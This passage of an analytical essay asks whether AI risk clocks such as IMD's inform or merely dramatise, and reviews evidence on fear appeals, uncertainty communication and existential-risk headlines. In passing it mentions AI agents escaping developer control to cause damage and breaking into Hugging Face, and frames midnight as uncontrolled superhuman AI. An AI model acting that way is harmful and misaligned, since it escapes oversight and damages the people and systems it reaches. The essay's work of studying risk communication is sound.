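The stronger defence is that people can dispute a defined forecast straight away. Critics complained that the institute had misreported the answers to an early LEAP question about the pace of AI progress. A blogger called titotal then explained the error in detail, and the institute revised its report. LEAP's experts also gave a 50 per cent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The institute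 decided that this didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models. Everyone can see the criterion, so someone could reasonably object that it is too narrow.

People can dispute the direction of a clock's moves too, but only midnight itself could show that a setting of 18 minutes is too high or too low. Leaving out the probability makes the clock's speculation harder to examine without reducing it.

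IMD could fix this without giving up the clock. With each new setting, its team could publish its probabilities for a few smaller events within two or three years, such as an AI agent outside its developer's control causing a billion dollars of damage. Readers would find out within a few settings whether the team's judgement was good, even if it gave no probability for midnight.

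## Do these indicators inform the public or dramatize the issue?

AI risk clocks probably attract attention better than they inform people, but no published experiment seems to have measured how they affect those who see them. The nearest evidence comes from research on news headlines, health warnings, climate messages and official statistics. Company grades and probability dashboards give readers more information, though nobody seems to have tested their effect on the public either.

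### Attention, belief, worry and action

A risk indicator can draw people's attention to a subject, make their beliefs about it more accurate, worry them, or lead them to act. It can easily do some of these without the others. Someone who sees "18 minutes to midnight" in a headline might wrongly conclude that disaster will strike in 2028, sleep badly and do nothing. A civil servant might instead read IMD's article about the clock's setting, learn that the European AI law exempts military uses, and start work on closing the gap without becoming any more worried.

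Research on climate change shows that the messages people share most can also discourage them from acting. In Scientific American, researchers who compared several ways of writing about climate change report that gloomy messages were highly effective at getting people to share information online but had no effect on beliefs about the climate or support for climate policies. An account of the study on the website Resilience adds that gloom was the best strategy for sharing and the worst for effortful action. People who read the gloomy messages did less for the environment than people in a neutral comparison group.

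IMD's stated aims cover most of these effects. It pitches the clock to mainstream media "to maximise impact and raise awareness", and hopes to influence policy and engage business leaders. It also says it wants to avoid alarm. Seeking attention and action with as little worry as possible is reasonable, but a countdown to midnight is an odd way to do it. IMD chose the image to symbolise urgency, and it's hard to persuade people that a danger to humanity is urgent without worrying them.

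### The case for a clock

IMD hoped that a familiar image would attract attention, and it attracted the Swiss watch magazine Europa Star. The magazine devoted an article to the report because it included a clock dial, but would be unlikely to review an ordinary report on AI risk.

A clock also gives journalists an occasion to write about a danger that has no natural news date. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' annual clock announcement, for example, gives newspapers a reason to mention nuclear arsenals in January. The Columbia Journalism Review notes that the Bulletin covers all things nuclear but is best known for this announcement.

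Readers who see the number may then read the reasons behind it. IMD says that its figures "highlight trends and trigger important discussions". Someone who opened its March 2026 article to check the clock could have learned about autonomous drones in Ukraine and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. This is the best argument that a clock informs the public, but its strength depends on how many people read past the number.

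Some evidence suggests that pictures help. *Nuclear weapons risk communication* reports that infographics worked best in a survey experiment on a national sample of Americans, which compared different formats for messages about preparing for a nuclear attack. But those messages were about actions that could save the reader's life. A clock face gives no instructions, so the result supports using images more than it supports using clocks.

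### The case against

Gizmodo's complaint that doomsday clocks are "inscrutable" is partly about false precision. A setting of 18 minutes implies that someone had grounds to rule out 17 and 19. Europa Star accepted IMD's clock uncritically, calling it "a measuring instrument that must be precisely regulated". The writer was enjoying the comparison with watchmaking, but a reader could easily conclude that the clock measures something.

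The same headline, which begins "For the Love of God", also conveys fatigue. People may stop listening after repeated warnings, especially when a clock's hands always move the same way, as IMD's have so far. This is plausible but hard to test, since public interest can fade for many other reasons.

A more serious objection is that these indicators could make people fatalistic. According to the researchers writing in Scientific American, the climate scientist Michael Mann and the data researcher Hannah Ritchie had warned that gloom could demoralise people into inaction, and the results on beliefs and policy support bore out that warning. SJ Beard, who studies existential risk at the University of Cambridge, makes a similar point in Mr Porter's *How To Stop Worrying About The End Of The World*: "It is when we feel frozen that anxiety turns into despair". Beard advises asking what one can do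 about the danger.

People who expect the end of the world aren't necessarily fatalistic, however. In surveys of more than 3,400 people in the United States and Canada, nearly a third of the Americans expected the world to end in their lifetime, according to Particle.news' *Study Finds Apocalyptic Beliefs Widespread in North America*. Americans who thought the end was near and would be caused by humans were more likely to support sweeping action against global threats. PsyPost's *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* reports that each participant answered questions about one category of threat, and that the technological category included unregulated AI.

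A clock close to midnight encourages those two beliefs, that the end is near and that people are bringing it about. The researchers found that people who already held these beliefs also favoured action, but they didn't give anyone the beliefs to see what would happen. The beliefs and the support for action could both stem from something else, such as an interest in politics. The surveys are therefore a reason to doubt that fear of the end always paralyses people, but only weak evidence that a clock would move them to act.

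The last objection is that clocks advertise their makers. IMD sells executive courses on AI, and its clock put the school's name into news stories about the fate of humanity. *Overcome The Dangers Of Autonomous AI*, a story on the Indonesian news site VOI, presents the clock as a joint creation of IMD and its funder, TONOMUS, which made an investor in AI look like a protector against its dangers. But publicity for the maker doesn't make a warning wrong, and the Bulletin's clock has drawn attention to nuclear weapons as well as to the magazine.

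### What the press told its readers

IMD relies on the media to reach the public, so what most people learn from the clock depends on what journalists report. Six pieces by outsiders give some idea of what that is, but they are too few to represent all the coverage.

VOI reported Wade's call for regulation and his remark about phases of risk, which InfoKomputer also carried. VOI mentioned the clock but didn't report what time it showed or how IMD had set it. Electronics Media reprinted the press release.

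Europa Star did better, giving the setting, the three dimensions and the role of regulation, and asking what midnight would mean. But it also compared the "terrifying" 90 seconds of the Doomsday Clock with IMD's "more comfortable" 29 minutes and told readers not to panic. The comparison was meaningless, and it made a warning sound reassuring. Because IMD borrowed the Doomsday Clock's famous image, its setting gets compared with those 90 seconds, and almost any setting looks mild next to them.

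Of the six, only Gizmodo attacked the clock's credentials. The Intelligibberish blog post was the only one about a later setting, and it misstated both the launch date and how far the clock had moved.

None of these outlets could have explained how IMD turns evidence into minutes, because IMD hasn't disclosed its method. IMD did explain at length why it moved the clock. If the wider coverage also clustered around the launch, IMD's clock has been less effective than the Bulletin's at generating recurring news coverage, and the reasons for its moves have mostly reached people who visit IMD's website.

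### Do warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Some critics think talk of an AI catastrophe does harm even when it gets attention. *Big bang, low bar*, which disputes this view, quotes a *Nature* editorial: "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive." According to the article, the editors wanted to discuss the actual risks of AI today and how to contain them. Critics could easily say the same of a clock whose midnight represents uncontrolled superhuman AI.

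*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks one version of the argument into steps. In this version, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, which then draw attention away from real harms. Each step needs evidence, and the first may be wrong about cause and effect, because the success of ChatGPT could have produced both the investment and the fear. Still, the article accepts that some distraction could occur if a warning is very abstract, concerns only systems that don't exist yet, and explicitly plays down present harms. IMD's clock face is very abstract, but its articles don't meet the other two conditions, since they discuss existing weapons, job losses and products.

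The best evidence comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, mostly from the US and some from Britain. One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short opening text. A second read about immediate harms, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style wouldn't affect the results.

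The headlines about existential threats made people rate AI as more capable of causing catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. That is about 6 or 7 per cent of the scale's range. Concern about immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the smaller rise might be chance given the number of tests. If warnings of catastrophe distracted people from immediate harms, that concern should have fallen.

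One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and it didn't recur in the larger third experiment. People in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

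These findings apply fairly well to the clock in one respect, because most people would see the clock in a headline. But the participants read five headlines with some content, whereas a clock headline may offer little more than a number. They also read the headlines only once, and a clock is supposed to influence people over years. The experiments took place two years before AI agents broke into Hugging Face, so people may react differently now.

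*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, accepts that the experiments count against a simple distraction effect on individuals, but notes that they leave open how warnings affect public agendas, funding and regulators. A parliament may have time for only one AI bill this year, even if citizens can worry about deepfakes and extinction at the same time. IMD explicitly wants to influence policymakers, so this untested effect on institutions matters most for its clock.

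### Does fear make people act?

Psychologists have studied this question for decades by giving people frightening messages about smoking, disease or dangerous driving. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 127 articles covering 248 samples and about 27,000 people. In each experiment, one group received a frightening message and another received a milder one or none. Researchers then measured how far people's attitudes, intentions or behaviour moved in the direction the message recommended.

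They measured the effect as d, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread among individuals. The average d was 0.29, so the average person in the frightened group was more persuaded than about 61 per cent of the comparison group. If there were no effect, that figure would be 50 per cent.

| Comparison in Tannenbaum and colleagues | Effect (d) |
|---|---|
| All frightening messages | 0.29 |
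| With assurance that the advice works or is feasible | 0.43 |
| Without such assurance | 0.21 |
| Advice to do something once | 0.43 |
| Advice to do something repeatedly | 0.21 |
| University students | 0.34 |
| General public | 0.14 |
| Strong fear compared with moderate fear | −0.05 |

Frightening messages are modestly effective, and more effective when they also tell people what to do. Messages without such guidance still had a positive effect, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which frightening messages backfired. This is evidence against the strongest version of the fatalism argument.

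Dolores Albarracín, one of the researchers, warned in the University of Illinois' *There is something to fear* (2015) against seeing fear as a "panacea", because the effect is small. She also said that a frightening message more than doubles the probability of change, which is hard to reconcile with the average effect of 0.29. By a standard conversion, that effect makes the odds of change about 1.7 times as high, and the probability rises by less than the odds.

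A later analysis, *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022), distinguished between telling people that the recommended action works and telling them that they can do it. Across 158 comparisons, messages that said the action works had an effect of 0.35, compared with 0.18 for those that didn't mention it. Telling people that they could do it made no detectable difference. Many of the studies were also in the earlier analysis, so this one refines the earlier findings rather than independently confirming them.

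IMD's clock does badly by this standard, at least for ordinary readers. A health campaign can tell people to get a vaccine and add that the vaccine prevents the disease. IMD calls for regulation and asks technology companies to take precautions. A minister or a chief executive can act on that, but IMD gives most people who see the clock nothing they can do. Even a minister can't be certain which rules would work.

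The effect also depends on the subject. Eighty per cent of the messages that Bigsby and Albarracín analysed were about health. The effect was 0.52 for vaccines, disease and weight, but only 0.06 for environmental and social concerns. Those concerns resemble AI risk more closely, because one person's behaviour hardly changes the danger. Tannenbaum and colleagues had found 0.24 for a similar group of topics, counting changes in attitudes as well as in behaviour. The 0.06 and 0.24 figures each rest on few studies, and they differ too much for either to be a good forecast for AI.

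Climate research also contradicts the finding that fear never backfires. Besides the drop in effortful action, Medical Xpress (2010) reports experiments in which doomsday messages made people more sceptical about global warming, particularly those who believed strongly that the world is just. One of these experiments had only 45 participants, so it deserves little weight by itself. *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000) offers an explanation that fits both sets of results. Frightened people may try to control the danger, which makes sense when a vaccine is available, or they may try to control their fear by avoiding the message, which is tempting when nothing they can do seems to help.

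The comparison of strong with moderate fear, which rests on only 21 samples, suggests that beyond a certain point more frightening messages are no more persuasive. If so, moving the clock's hands from 20 minutes to 18 wouldn't persuade many people who were unmoved at 20. The new reasons that IMD publishes with each move might persuade them.

Tannenbaum and colleagues also suspect that warnings from a trusted public body work better than warnings from a group with something to gain. They couldn't test this, because most studies included little information about who had issued the message. An answer would be useful because IMD has something to gain from its clock.

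### Would admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Communicators often leave out uncertainty because they fear that people will stop believing them. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this fear in four online experiments with 4,249 participants. In the first, one group read only that Britain had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed people. A second group also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

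Trust in the number, rated on a seven-point scale and averaged over this topic and two others, was 4.52 when uncertainty wasn't mentioned, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague sentence. Over all four experiments, the range lowered trust in the number slightly (d = 0.15) and the vague sentence lowered it more (d = 0.55). The range had almost no effect on trust in the people who produced the number.

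The researchers then ran a test on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about an article on unemployment. Readers who saw the rate of 3.9 per cent with a range of 3.7 to 4.1 thought it less certain than other readers did, but they didn't trust it significantly less.

A clock is about the future, and people might judge forecasts differently from current statistics. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) studied this during the COVID-19 pandemic in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*. They first repeated the experiment with 10,519 people in 12 countries, using the share of infected people in their seventies who need hospital care, and got similar results with smaller effects. They then showed 2,309 people in Britain either a current or a predicted number of daily deaths. The forecast was 591, with a range of 371 to 1,081. The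 range didn't significantly reduce trust in either number, but the vague sentence did.

IMD takes the less trusted approach. On its web page it acknowledges "the inherent uncertainties in forecasting AI risks", but it gives the setting as a single number of minutes. It could ask each team member for a setting and publish the spread, for example 18 minutes with individual judgements from 12 to 25 (invented figures). The experiments suggest that this would reduce trust only slightly.

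A range around an unemployment estimate shows where the true number probably lies. A clock has no true number of minutes, so its range would show only how far the team's members disagree. Readers could still use it to judge whether a two-minute move was large or small compared with that disagreement. A range on a probability dashboard can mean more, because its forecasts are about events that will either happen or not.

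A range might also fail to make a number seem less certain. In the British pandemic study, people who saw a range thought the figure no more uncertain than people who saw none did. In one of the earlier experiments, making the range four times as wide didn't significantly change how uncertain people thought the number was. Some readers distrust ranges. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review, reports that in a group of older studies between 25 and 49 per cent of participants took ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8 and 20 per cent took them as a sign of the opposite.

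Trust in an indicator isn't always worth preserving. If readers rely less on a figure of 18 minutes after learning that a team chose it by judgement on a scale without units, they have understood it better.

### How to test a clock

Discover Magazine's *The Doomsday Clock’s Advance Toward Destruction Mirrors a Decline in Our Well-Being* reports a study that linked the clock's advance to declining mental and physical health. The article notes that correlation doesn't establish causation, which matters here because wars and pandemics can harm people's health and also lead the Bulletin to move the clock's hands. The link could therefore exist even if nobody had heard of the clock.

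An experiment would answer more of this question. Participants could read one of four versions of the same article about recent AI developments: with no indicator, with a clock setting, with the setting and some advice on what to do, or with a probability and its definition. Researchers would then ask them what they remembered, what they thought the indicator meant, how worried they were, and whether they would sign a petition or write to a politician. They would repeat the questions a month later to see which effects lasted.

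The belief questions would be the most revealing. If a third of readers in the clock groups thought IMD had predicted a date, and hardly anyone else did, the clock would be misinforming people, however much attention it attracted. If readers in those groups remembered more of the reasons than other readers did, the clock would be informing them.

Such an experiment wouldn't be expensive. It would need about 800 people in each of four groups, or 3,200 in all, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.14, the figure for the general public in the research on fear. Hoes and Gilardi's first experiment had 3,000 people. They also measured support for a petition on responsible AI development, although their article concentrates on beliefs.

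Researchers have begun to test how arguments about AI risk affect an audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026 that asked people about the risk and its priority before and after they heard the case. The same questions would suit a test of a clock, but people who go to a talk on AI catastrophe aren't typical of the public. The test would also need a comparison group to separate the clock's effect from that of the accompanying article.

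### September 2026

AI risk became a prominent public issue in September 2026 for reasons unrelated to any clock. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, said that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". His resignation drew public attention to AI safety, according to the Time article *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026).

Tang points out that such claims were not new in AI circles. She thinks this one spread because Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher still at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Both men had inside knowledge, and Coxon had given up his job. Their statements named an event and a deadline, which made them both more specific and more dramatic than a clock setting.

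Tang's essay *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock* mentions a clock only in its title and gives no setting. Her point would be the same at 18 minutes to midnight or at eight. She used the clock to say that people can still act, and "reset" implies that the hands can go back, whereas a countdown usually suggests that time is running out.

Tang also advised readers, in the meantime, to use small AI models for everyday tasks, keep the freedom to switch between systems, and have more than one person present when AI does important work, so that anyone who notices a problem can call for a pause. Two readers' comments below the essay suggest why this advice matters. One reader was struggling not to be paralysed by the news, and the other thanked Tang for an optimism that makes action possible.

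Tang's steps are all easy to follow. But Bigsby and Albarracín found that people respond to evidence that an action works, and it's far from clear that using a small model on a phone makes a catastrophe at a leading laboratory less likely. Tang compares using a small model to buying a refrigerator that doesn't harm the ozone layer, and she acknowledges that companies changed their refrigerants only once the Montreal Protocol set a deadline. By her own account, then, an international agreement is the action most likely to work, and individual readers can do little to bring one about.

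A clock may add little attention while AI risk is already on magazine covers, but it might help later, when interest fades. *Apocalypse now or later* (2024) surveyed the same 397 Italians three times while news about war declined. Their estimates of the risk of nuclear war fell as the news did. The danger may have fallen too, but their estimates could also have depended on how often they were reminded of it. A clock reviewed on a fixed date would remind people of a risk even in a year with little news about it.

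A clock could also help people make sense of a crowded debate. In September, newspaper readers read about a resignation, several hacking incidents, an open letter and new promises from the companies, but had no easy way to tell whether the danger had grown since spring. A respected group that had applied the same standards for years could have given a judgement, with reasons. But in early September, IMD still explained its clock's setting by the events of the previous winter.
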